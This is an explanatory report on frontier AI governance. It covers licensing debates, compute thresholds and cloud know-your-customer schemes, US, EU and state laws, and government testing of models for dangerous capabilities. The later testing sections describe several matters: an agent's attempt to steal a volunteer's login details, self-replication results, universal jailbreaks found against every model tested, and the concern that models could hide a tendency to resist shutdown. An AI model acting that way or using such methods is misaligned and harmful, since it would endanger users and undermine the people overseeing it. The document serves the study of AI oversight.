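The main objection to licensing is that it could protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. Compliance requires lawyers, security staff and outside testers. Much of that cost is the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a large lab can absorb it more easily than a new rival.

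Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to be able to withdraw a model quickly if new risks emerged, which is impossible once anyone can download it. A regulator that made this a licence condition would in effect ban open release of the models it covered. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that open models lower costs and let academics study systems they could never afford to train, but thought frontier models might need tighter control until their developers could show that release was safe.

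In the summer of 2023, GovAI held a webinar in which Anderljung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI debated the paper with two guests who had an interest in open models: Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, and Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research institute fast.ai. Both guests had already given feedback on the paper. Howard's essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which came up in the discussion, argued that strict licensing would concentrate power in the few organisations that still had full access to the models, and that governments should regulate how people use AI rather than its development.

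Anderljung, Schuett and Trager's main answer was that only a handful of rich companies would need a licence, because they expected a frontier model to cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars in compute alone. Other companies would face few or no burdens. The full paper also suggested exempting all models below a compute threshold and subsidising smaller developers' compliance. Smaller firms could build products on a model with more confidence if its original developer had dealt with its dangers.

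This is a fairly good answer to the worry about start-ups, since a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can probably afford a safety team. It is a weaker answer to Howard, who was also concerned about people who would never train a frontier model but might want to study or modify one. They would lose access even if very few companies needed a licence.

The authors acknowledged that licensing could centralise power and wanted governments to police abuses of market dominance alongside it. CLTR's contributor called the criticism reasonable and suggested keeping developers liable for some harms even after they met the licence conditions, so that compliance would not become a box-ticking exercise. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager also said it was healthy to suspect bias in a paper with authors from the labs.

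Other readers complained that the paper asked for too little. One online critic thought fines and public criticism were an absurd response to a danger that might kill everyone. The critic especially objected to reserving the harshest penalties for companies that repeatedly ignored a regulator's instructions, since even one violation might be catastrophic. The critic wanted government auditors to check compliance while a model was training and stop the run if the developer broke the rules.

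A contributor to the paper replied that perfect compliance might be impossible, and did not think it necessary for current models or those of the very near future. The group had wanted proposals that academics, companies and charities could all support, so that regulation would be in place before far more dangerous models arrived. That explains the caution, but the critic had found a real gap, because Anderljung and colleagues discussed oversight of development mostly as a way for regulators to learn and said little about stopping a training run already under way.

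### Dario Amodei's proposal of 2026

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI lab, called for the government to have the power to block training. He had previously supported laws that required companies to publish information about safety, but now argued that it was time for binding rules, and compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs. He proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety in the United States. He also said President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

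Anthropic's accompanying framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block deployment.

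On 30 November Amodei extended the proposal to training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security.
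- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with roughly the access of an employee.
- A waiting period, perhaps of 60 to 90 days, would delay the use of a much stronger model to build the next one.
- The law would also limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Under the testing principle, the government could block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wanted a defined administrative process for these decisions so that they would not be arbitrary or secret. Under the pacing principle, a qualified agency would also hold back models whose capabilities had outpaced their safeguards. Amodei now preferred this to capping the compute that companies use for research. Amodei still opposed a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

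The combination is more exactly a veto, though the commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described it as close to a "license to train". A company that hears nothing from the government must wait under a licence but may carry on under a veto. The practical difference would be small if the law made companies wait for their test results before going ahead, and much larger if they could test and train at the same time.

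David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large labs could absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sold a single family of models, but that the same rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). On the left, Noah had supported regulation in September but did not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI (Noah, 2026, *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*).

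Amodei also asked that compliance with the new law not protect companies from lawsuits, and that a federal law not override stricter state laws. Both requests count against the charge of capture, because a company trying to use regulation to protect itself would want the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted the passages making these requests with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But Amodei would hold companies responsible only when they failed to take reasonable care, which is easier on developers than the strict liability that FLI proposed in 2023.

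Sacks's point about fixed costs holds whatever Amodei's motives are, but how much it matters depends on which models the law covers. Amodei's principles concern frontier models, so they would exclude most of the small custom models Sacks had in mind. VandeHei and Allen noted that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. A law that covered those models would create the burden Sacks described.

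Amodei has found few allies for the blocking power. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. According to Parekh, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day that called for shared limits on AI capabilities but proposed no government role or enforcement.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

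Neither the United States nor the European Union licenses frontier models. VandeHei and Allen counted no new American laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slower pace in September. The leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House in that time.

Several states have gone further than Congress without requiring developers to get permission. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, examined the first year of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Amodei described the New York and Illinois laws as transparency legislation too. In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of frontier models to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* examines the uncertain scope of that duty.

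China's 2023 rules on generative AI come closer to licensing. They require providers of public-facing services that could influence opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. But these requirements depend on a service's influence on the public, so a company could train a dangerous model for its own use without having to meet them.

In the United States, Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Senate Democrats have promised to prioritise AI. A licensing bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expected this requirement to favour lighter rules.

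## Oversight of computing power

A government cannot license or inspect a training run it does not know about. Supporters of rules for frontier AI therefore needed something officials could monitor while a company was still building a model, and most chose computing power.

Building a model also takes talent, data and algorithms, but these are hard to track. Researchers change jobs, and datasets and algorithms are easy to copy. Compute, by contrast, comes from physical chips, and training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of specialised ones running for months. Few companies make such chips, and few can afford to use them on that scale. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) adds that a regulator can also verify after training how much compute was used.

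The compute used to train a model is also a rough guide to what it can do, and no other input that officials could easily count was a better one. The Future of Life Institute cited an estimate that OpenAI had used about eight times as much compute for GPT-4 as Google had for Minerva, the next largest model, and about seventy times as much as for GPT-3.

### How a compute threshold works

A common rule of thumb for language models gives the total:

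training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each one.

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six gives an estimated training compute of about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is above a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and below one of 10<sup>26</sup>. To reach the higher threshold with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

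Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the cost of training runs at these thresholds in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024). He assumed Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed and renting for $2 an hour each. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would then take about 35 million chip-hours, or nearly five months with 10,000 chips, and cost about $69 million. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take a tenth as many chip-hours and cost a tenth as much. These estimates exclude salaries, data and failed experiments.

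These thresholds count total operations, not speed, so a slow cluster can cross one if it runs for long enough. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024) mistakenly described the American threshold as a number of calculations per second.

### The first British proposals

CLTR argued for compute oversight in August 2022, seven months before the pause letter, when it responded to a British government review of the country's computing needs. The response, *Future of compute review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2022), had five authors from CLTR, Cambridge and Anthropic. Clark was one of the two from Anthropic.

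They first asked the government to give academics more compute, partly so that people outside the companies could scrutinise commercial research. They also wanted the government to monitor how developers used compute. *Future of compute review* outlines a "tiered" system, in which the amount of compute a project used would determine how closely the government looked at it.

Anthropic's role is open to suspicion because it was helping to design the oversight of its own industry. But the monitoring would have applied mainly to companies like Anthropic, and better computers would have helped academics check Anthropic's claims.

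The government's review, published in 2023, recommended a national research computing resource but did not take up the proposed monitoring. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2023) called this a missed opportunity. Whittlestone and Avin wrote it with Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Girish Sastry of OpenAI. They wanted developers to report very large training runs or obtain a licence for them, and compute providers to carry out know-your-customer checks to establish who their large customers were and what they were doing.

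### FLI's risk assessments and chip alarms

FLI cited the 2022 submission in its April 2023 brief and asked for more. It wanted a risk assessment before anyone could use large amounts of compute. The assessment would include a plan for reducing the risks and would cover dangers arising later, when other companies built products on the model.

To enforce this, governments would monitor compute use at data centres. They would also regulate the supply of chips so that firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could alert regulators to an unauthorised training run. FLI cited a detailed design by Yonadav Shavit of Harvard for checking how developers train their models.

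The firmware is the most ambitious part. Each chip does only a small share of a large training run, so an alarm would have to detect that thousands of chips were working on the same model. Owners would also have reasons to disable it. FLI's brief addresses neither problem and does not specify how much compute counts as "large".

The know-your-customer proposal was easier to put into practice. Since October 2022 the United States had required licences to export advanced chips to China and certain other destinations, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud. FLI wanted cloud providers and all high-volume suppliers of components to check who their customers were.

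### Know-your-customer checks for cloud providers

In October 2023, Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School and Heim worked this idea out in detail in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They borrowed from American banking law, which requires banks to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious activity. Microsoft had already called for something similar in AI.

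The scheme relies on records that cloud companies already keep. They bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into a total number of operations without looking at a customer's code or data. When a customer approached the threshold, the provider would collect the customer's registration documents, the names of its directors and the identity of anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it. The provider would check these against government registries.

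The provider would then compare the customer with a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Warning signs might include appearing on a sanctions list, having unexplained funding, or requesting far more compute than leading models normally need. The provider would report a match to the Department of Commerce and refuse service if the rules required it.

Egan and Heim suggested setting the initial threshold at the amount of compute used for models such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, which would have affected only a handful of developers. They wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. It might lower the threshold if better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less compute, or raise it if society's defences improved.

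They preferred these checks to a ban on Chinese use of American cloud services, as a bill in Congress had proposed. A ban might push Chinese customers to build up their own suppliers. A cloud provider can also cut off a customer at any moment, whereas a government cannot recall a chip once it has been exported.

American regulators did not enforce the bank reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers then began splitting their deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could similarly divide a training run among several accounts or providers. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information to catch this, and asked the government to clarify how providers could do so without breaking antitrust law.

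A provider also cannot easily tell what a customer is doing. Training a model and running one for millions of users both take a great deal of compute, and some cloud services are designed so that the provider cannot see a customer's data. Egan and Heim thought the way a customer's chips were networked might give a clue.

The larger gap is that a company training on its own chips has no provider to check it. Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies might keep equivalent records of their internal use, but left this for further research. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues later argued that compute providers should have their own legal obligations in AI regulation.

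### A global cap on compute

Customer checks would let a developer use any amount of compute once the provider was satisfied. Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group Control AI and the AI company Conjecture, and Akash Wasil, also of Control AI, wanted to limit that amount. They wrote for the governments about to meet at the British summit.

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed two thresholds for computing power. Above a "moratorium threshold", initially 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, only a new international institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), could develop AI systems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.) Companies working between that threshold and a lower "danger threshold", which the paper did not quantify, would have to convince a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low.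 MAGIC would not interfere below the danger threshold.

They wanted one major country to begin with a national cap and a "kill switch", a procedure for halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use. Officials would practise it every few months, for instance by arranging with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Most of the major AI powers would then sign a treaty within a year of the summit.

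This is closer to the pause letter than anything else in the debate, and it sets the numerical limit that the letter lacked. But 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP was very low. Google had used roughly that much to train PaLM, and FLI estimated that GPT-4 had used well over that. The cap would have stopped every leading lab from training a successor to its current model. Miotti and Wasil thought this was necessary because algorithms kept improving and some experts expected human-level AI within a few years. They did not explain why the United States, whose companies led the field, would agree to be first.

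### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden chose reporting. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), signed on 30 October, told the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Until the department wrote its own technical definitions, the order set three thresholds:

- **Models:** more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training.
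- **Biological models:** more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA.
- **Computing clusters:** a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second in a single data centre with fast internal connections.

A cluster of that size could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under twelve days at its maximum speed. It would contain about 50,000 H100 chips, according to Clark's figures.

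A company developing or planning a model above the threshold had to tell the government about the model's training and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who held the model's parameters and the results of tests that tried to make the model do dangerous things. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

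The order also included a limited know-your-customer check. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, and to make foreign resellers verify their customers' identities. Egan and Heim wanted checks on domestic customers too. Their later comment to the government, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, described their scheme as building on the order.

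The reporting requirement meets the four-part test of actor, duty, trigger and enforcement much better than most of the 2023 demands. But it only required companies to report, so a company whose model failed every safety test could still release it after disclosing the results. The threshold for models was also higher than any publicly known model had reached when Biden signed the order, so at first it covered only plans for larger models.

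### Where the 10<sup>26</sup> rule came from

Anderljung and colleagues had already suggested the order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as a possible starting point in July 2023. The order's definition of a dangerous model also resembles theirs. Its three examples (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and evading human control through deception) all have close versions in their paper.

A more direct route runs through RAND, a research organisation that has long worked for the American government. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked in the Biden White House. On 8 March 2023, two weeks before the date on the pause letter, he advised senators to consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware went and what people used it for (Matheny 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*).

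RAND's Jeff Alstott, another former White House official, gave the Senate a fuller list on 19 September. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) made six recommendations, including reports on large computing clusters, know-your-customer checks and security rules for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Biden signed the order six weeks later.

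Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped to write the executive order. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised that reporting in a 2024 letter to Matheny. According to the letter, RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's title) and some colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, which contains the compute rules. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help shortly before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

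Cruz was a hostile witness. He accused the administration of using AI safety as a pretext for censorship, and his letter asserts that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. That is an exaggeration, because several reached the order in a weaker form:

| Alstott's recommendation (September) | Executive Order 14110 (October) |
|---|---|
| Report clusters of more than about 10,000 advanced chips | Report clusters, but only much larger ones |
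| Know-your-customer checks on anyone doing a very large computation | Reports and identity checks for foreign customers |
| Compulsory security for models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Report the security measures in place |
| Independent assessment, with power to hold back unsafe models | Report the company's own test results |
| Compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders | A screening framework, binding on research that federal agencies fund |

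There is still strong evidence that RAND helped to shape the compute rules, because the overlap in subject and threshold is too close to be a coincidence and RAND acknowledged contributing. The evidence does not establish who first chose the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, since Alstott could have taken it from Anderljung and colleagues or from conversations that both groups were having. The White House evidently also removed the strongest elements, above all the power to hold back a model.

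### Revocation and the laws that followed

Presidents can revoke executive orders, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025. Compute thresholds set by statute are harder to undo. The EU had already put one in its AI Act, and California and New York enacted theirs later in 2025.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
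| Further test for the heaviest duties | – | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Largest state fine | – | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
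| Status in December 2026 | Duties in effect since August 2025 | In effect since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European threshold is ten times lower than the American ones. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains that a general-purpose model above the European threshold counts as a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The Llama model in the worked example exceeds that threshold, but neither state law would cover it.

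New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million of compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, uses revenue to identify large developers. It also lowers the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

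The revenue test spares universities and small companies, but it also lets a well-funded lab with little revenue avoid the heaviest duties, even if it trains a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The lab would still have to publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents, but the law firm Davis Polk points out that New York reserves its civil penalties for large developers.

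Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could override all three state laws, but it has not passed either of the two drafts that would do so. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a bipartisan House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would override them and give the federal government power to block dangerous models.

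### Whether compute still indicates danger

Critics object that a model's training compute is an increasingly poor guide to what it can do. Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, wrote in July 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told the Associated Press that the measure was starting to become obsolete because developers were getting more from smaller models. The investor Ben Horowitz worried instead that a threshold would cover useful models, and asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model of that size.

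Horowitz's objection has force against a cap like Miotti and Wasil's, but little against the laws now in effect, which would let a company train the cancer model but would require the company to publish its safety precautions.

Hooker and Jernite's criticism is harder to answer, because a fixed threshold can fail in both directions. A dangerous model may need fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations as algorithms improve, and more harmless models will exceed that number as chips get cheaper. Egan and Heim accepted that some specialised models trained with little compute already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and they wanted other safeguards for those models. The lower threshold for biological models in Biden's order was one attempt at such a safeguard. Training thresholds also don't count the compute a developer uses after training, when a model works through a problem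 at length before answering.

Anthony Aguirre of FLI conceded to the Associated Press that the thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted, but called compute "sort of the best thing we have". Scott Wiener, the Californian senator behind the vetoed SB 1047, defended the threshold as a way to exclude models that tests had already found unable to cause critical harm. Both replies are strongest if a threshold only decides which developers must test their models and report the results, because the developer of a harmless model above it then just has some paperwork to do. They are weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, which a regulator might never examine. Regular revision would help, and Biden's order provided for it.

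The Trump administration has since tried to measure capability directly. In an order of 2 June 2026, the president told agencies to develop classified benchmarks for identifying "covered frontier models" and gave the National Security Agency the final decision. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using this provision to create a licensing requirement.

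Benchmarks can identify small but dangerous models that a compute threshold would miss, provided that developers submit them and the tests are good enough. But unlike a compute threshold, benchmarks cannot trigger a duty that begins before training.

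## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

A compute threshold lets a government choose which models to examine. To learn what those models can do, somebody has to test them.

The full version of the proposal that reached governments in 2023 had four steps. Experts define a dangerous capability. The developer tests the model for it before release. Outsiders repeat the test, because the developer has a financial interest in the result. The result then determines whether the developer may release the model, and with what restrictions.

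If officials feared that a chatbot could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, they could define the danger as an ability to produce laboratory instructions that would work. The developer would ask one group of amateurs to write such instructions with the model's help and another group to write them using only the internet, and biologists would mark both sets. A government team would then run the same experiment. If the amateurs using the model did much better, the company would have to withhold the model until it had safeguards that the government team could not get round.

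Two papers from May 2023 put this idea into a form that officials could use. GovAI staff wrote one and helped write the other.

### A method for finding extreme risks

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) supplied the method for testing models for dangerous capabilities. Ten of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind. The rest included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, GovAI, CLTR and the Alignment Research Center, which then housed ARC Evals. The paper used "extreme" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

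They separated what a model can do from what it tends to do. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure the first, and "alignment evaluations" measure the second, for instance by checking whether a model resists being shut down. Their list of dangerous capabilities has nine entries:

- attacking computer systems
- deceiving people
- persuading and manipulating them
- political strategy
- obtaining or building weapons
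- planning over long periods
- building other AI systems
- "situational awareness", which includes knowing whether one is in training, under test or in use
- escaping human control and spreading copies of oneself

Shevlane and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued the wrong goals. This approach relies mainly on capability tests, which is sensible because alignment is harder to test. A model that behaves well when asked about being shut down may behave differently when it can actually prevent a shutdown.

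Before training a model, developers would examine smaller or earlier models to try to forecast what the new one could do. They would then test the new model at intervals during training, before release and again afterwards. A sufficiently bad result should lead the developer to delay or pause training. The developer could then change its methods, train a weaker model, or restrict or cancel the release. The same checks might apply to models that a company used only internally, such as coding assistants for its own engineers.

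Shevlane and colleagues thought developers' own tests were essential, because a developer's staff know its model best and have the fullest access to it. But they also wanted outside researchers to study models and independent auditors to judge whether release was safe. ARC Evals had already tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" suggested that policymakers set up formal reporting of test results, invest in outside testers, require external audits of highly capable models, and write into regulation that models posing extreme risks should not be deployed. These proposals make clear who should act and what they should do, but they don't set a test score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release or a penalty for releasing it.

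### How far the experts agreed

GovAI also contributed a survey. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 specialists from AI labs, universities and civil society to rate 50 things that labs might do. Between 26 April and 8 May, 51 of them (55.4%) responded.

Of those who responded, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that labs should test for dangerous capabilities, and nobody disagreed. Third-party audits of models also had 98% agreement. Average agreement across all 50 practices was 85.2%.

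Support was weaker for practices that involved governments more directly. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), testing for dangerous capabilities averaged 1.9 and pausing development after finding them averaged 1.6. Registering large training runs with a government averaged 1.1, and notifying a government before deployment averaged 0.9. Lab employees rated notification 0.5 on average and academics rated it 1.5, but there were too few respondents for the difference to be statistically significant.

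Twenty-five respondents worked at AI labs. Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite and acknowledged that they had probably favoured people they knew. They also suspected that the abstract wording of the questions had made respondents more likely to agree. People can easily agree that a lab should pause when it finds a dangerous capability if nobody has specified the capability or how long the pause would last.

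Still, the survey could be useful to an official worried about industry resistance, because people inside the labs had accepted outside testing in principle. On average, they also rated the 50 practices more highly than academics or civil society did. However, the questions were about what labs should do, and agreement with that is weaker than support for a law compelling them to do it.

### Four voluntary arrangements

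Governments took up testing in four places in 2023. Companies took part voluntarily in all of them.

| Arrangement | Who could test the model | What followed a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | The company and outside experts | The company would publish its findings where it could do so responsibly |
| UK Frontier AI Taskforce | Government researchers and their partners, once companies gave access | No set consequence |
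| Bletchley testing statement | Outside evaluators, under each country's own arrangements | Governments planned to share findings where they safely could |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Institute researchers | The company received feedback and made its own decision |

The American text is the most specific about what to test. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The tests would cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication, and social harms such as bias. Several of these topics also appear in Shevlane and colleagues' list. The labs that had helped to write that paper were probably the most direct route for these ideas to reach the White House, but the White House did not cite a source.

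These promises covered only models more powerful overall than anything already released, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the testing promise applied only to major public releases. A company could keep a dangerous model for internal use without breaking these promises, although Shevlane and colleagues had warned about internal use two months earlier. The Center for AI Safety welcomed the promises in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* and hoped that "binding and detailed commitments" would follow.

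The British government wanted to do some of the testing itself. Time later reported that in May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had persuaded the heads of three AI companies to give the government access to their latest models before release. A new taskforce inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would examine the models.

Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or companies would be "marking their own homework". Beth Barnes started ARC Evals for the same reason. But the department needed outside help, because when Hogarth arrived in June it employed one researcher in frontier AI, with three years' experience, according to the taskforce's *First progress report* (2023).

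ARC Evals agreed to work with the Taskforce on risks "just beyond the frontier" before the November summit, while CAIS was to help the Taskforce deal with the wider scientific community. Paul Christiano and Jade Leung, who had both co-written the evaluation paper, also began helping the government to use the method it described. Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, joined the advisory board. Leung left OpenAI for the Taskforce in October, and by the following May she was chief technology officer of its successor, the UK AI Safety Institute, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report*.

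In September, the Frontier AI Taskforce reported that companies had committed to "deep model access". At the end of October, it had 11 partner organisations but was still working with the companies to secure that access, according to its *Second progress report* (2023).

On 2 November, the second day of the Bletchley summit, ten governments, the European Union and the leading AI companies endorsed testing models before and after release. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognised "their increasing role" in seeing that external evaluations took place. This went further than the White House text, which had left testing to the companies. But the governments committed only to plans and shared ambitions, and set no deadline for access to a model. The testing statement's list of participants did not include China, which had joined the broader Bletchley Declaration.

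### The UK AI Safety Institute

Sunak made the Taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would take no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

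The UK AI Safety Institute chose models to test by estimating how dangerous they might be, based on their training compute and how widely available they were. It kept its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the results. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes the institute as "a secondary check".

In one of its early demonstrations, prepared with METR for the summit, researchers told an AI agent to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered for the experiment. In one attempt, the agent researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but it failed to finish setting up an email account and a fake university website.

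*Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) said that by February 2024 the institute had begun testing models from "leading AI companies" before release. Politico soon reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all failed to share models before deployment and that only Google DeepMind had done so, according to a summary in CAIS's AI Safety Newsletter. Jack Clark of Anthropic called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Hogarth's and Politico's accounts are hard to reconcile, and secrecy about unreleased models makes it difficult to tell which was more accurate.

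Access did improve later, when the UK AI Safety Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an Anthropic model before release. But the terms of access matter as much as the date. Outside testers usually work through an API, an online connection that lets them send prompts and receive answers without having the model itself. After its first year, the UK institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it needed a version of each model without trained-in refusals, the ability to switch off other safeguards, and permission to give the model extra training. It also needed enough time, since a quick automated check took one to two weeks, including the report, and a deep examination by experts could take several more.

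### What the tests found

The institute had examined more than 30 systems when it published its first public overview in December 2025. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October of that year, nearly every measure had risen steeply:

- **Cyberattacks:** The best models completed half of the tasks suited to an apprentice, up from less than 9% in late 2023. One model in 2025 was the first to complete any task that normally requires a decade of experience.
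- **Biology:** Amateurs who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with amateurs who had only the internet.
- **Self-replication:** Two models succeeded on more than 60% of a set of simplified tasks, on which the best model of early 2023 had managed less than 5%. They were still poor at the later stages, such as keeping a copy running.

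The biology test closely resembles the imagined experiment at the start of this section, and it had the dangerous outcome. It doesn't show that an amateur could make a weapon, because carrying out a protocol is much harder than writing one. But the institute's other studies found that novices could complete difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help.

The institute's testers got past the safeguards of every system they examined by finding a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting round a model's refusals across many kinds of harmful request. This took an expert ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute did not identify the models or their developers, so readers cannot use the results to compare companies.

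### Capabilities that tests miss

A failed attempt shows only that a model did not do something under the conditions of the test. Shevlane and colleagues made this point in 2023, and the institute later measured how much the conditions matter. Its staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools they gave to one model. The model had not changed, but its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, and a determined attacker could spend much longer than two weeks. The institute still often lacked permission to give models extra training, and it warned that it might be underestimating what they could do.

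The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of technology, also warned that companies can train a model on the test questions or change it after the evaluation. Its *Safety first?* (2024) argued that safety depends on how people use a product, so a laboratory test of the underlying model reveals little about an app built on it. This objection applies most to harms such as bad advice or discrimination, and less to weapons, where the worry is that a capability exists at all and that somebody will find it.

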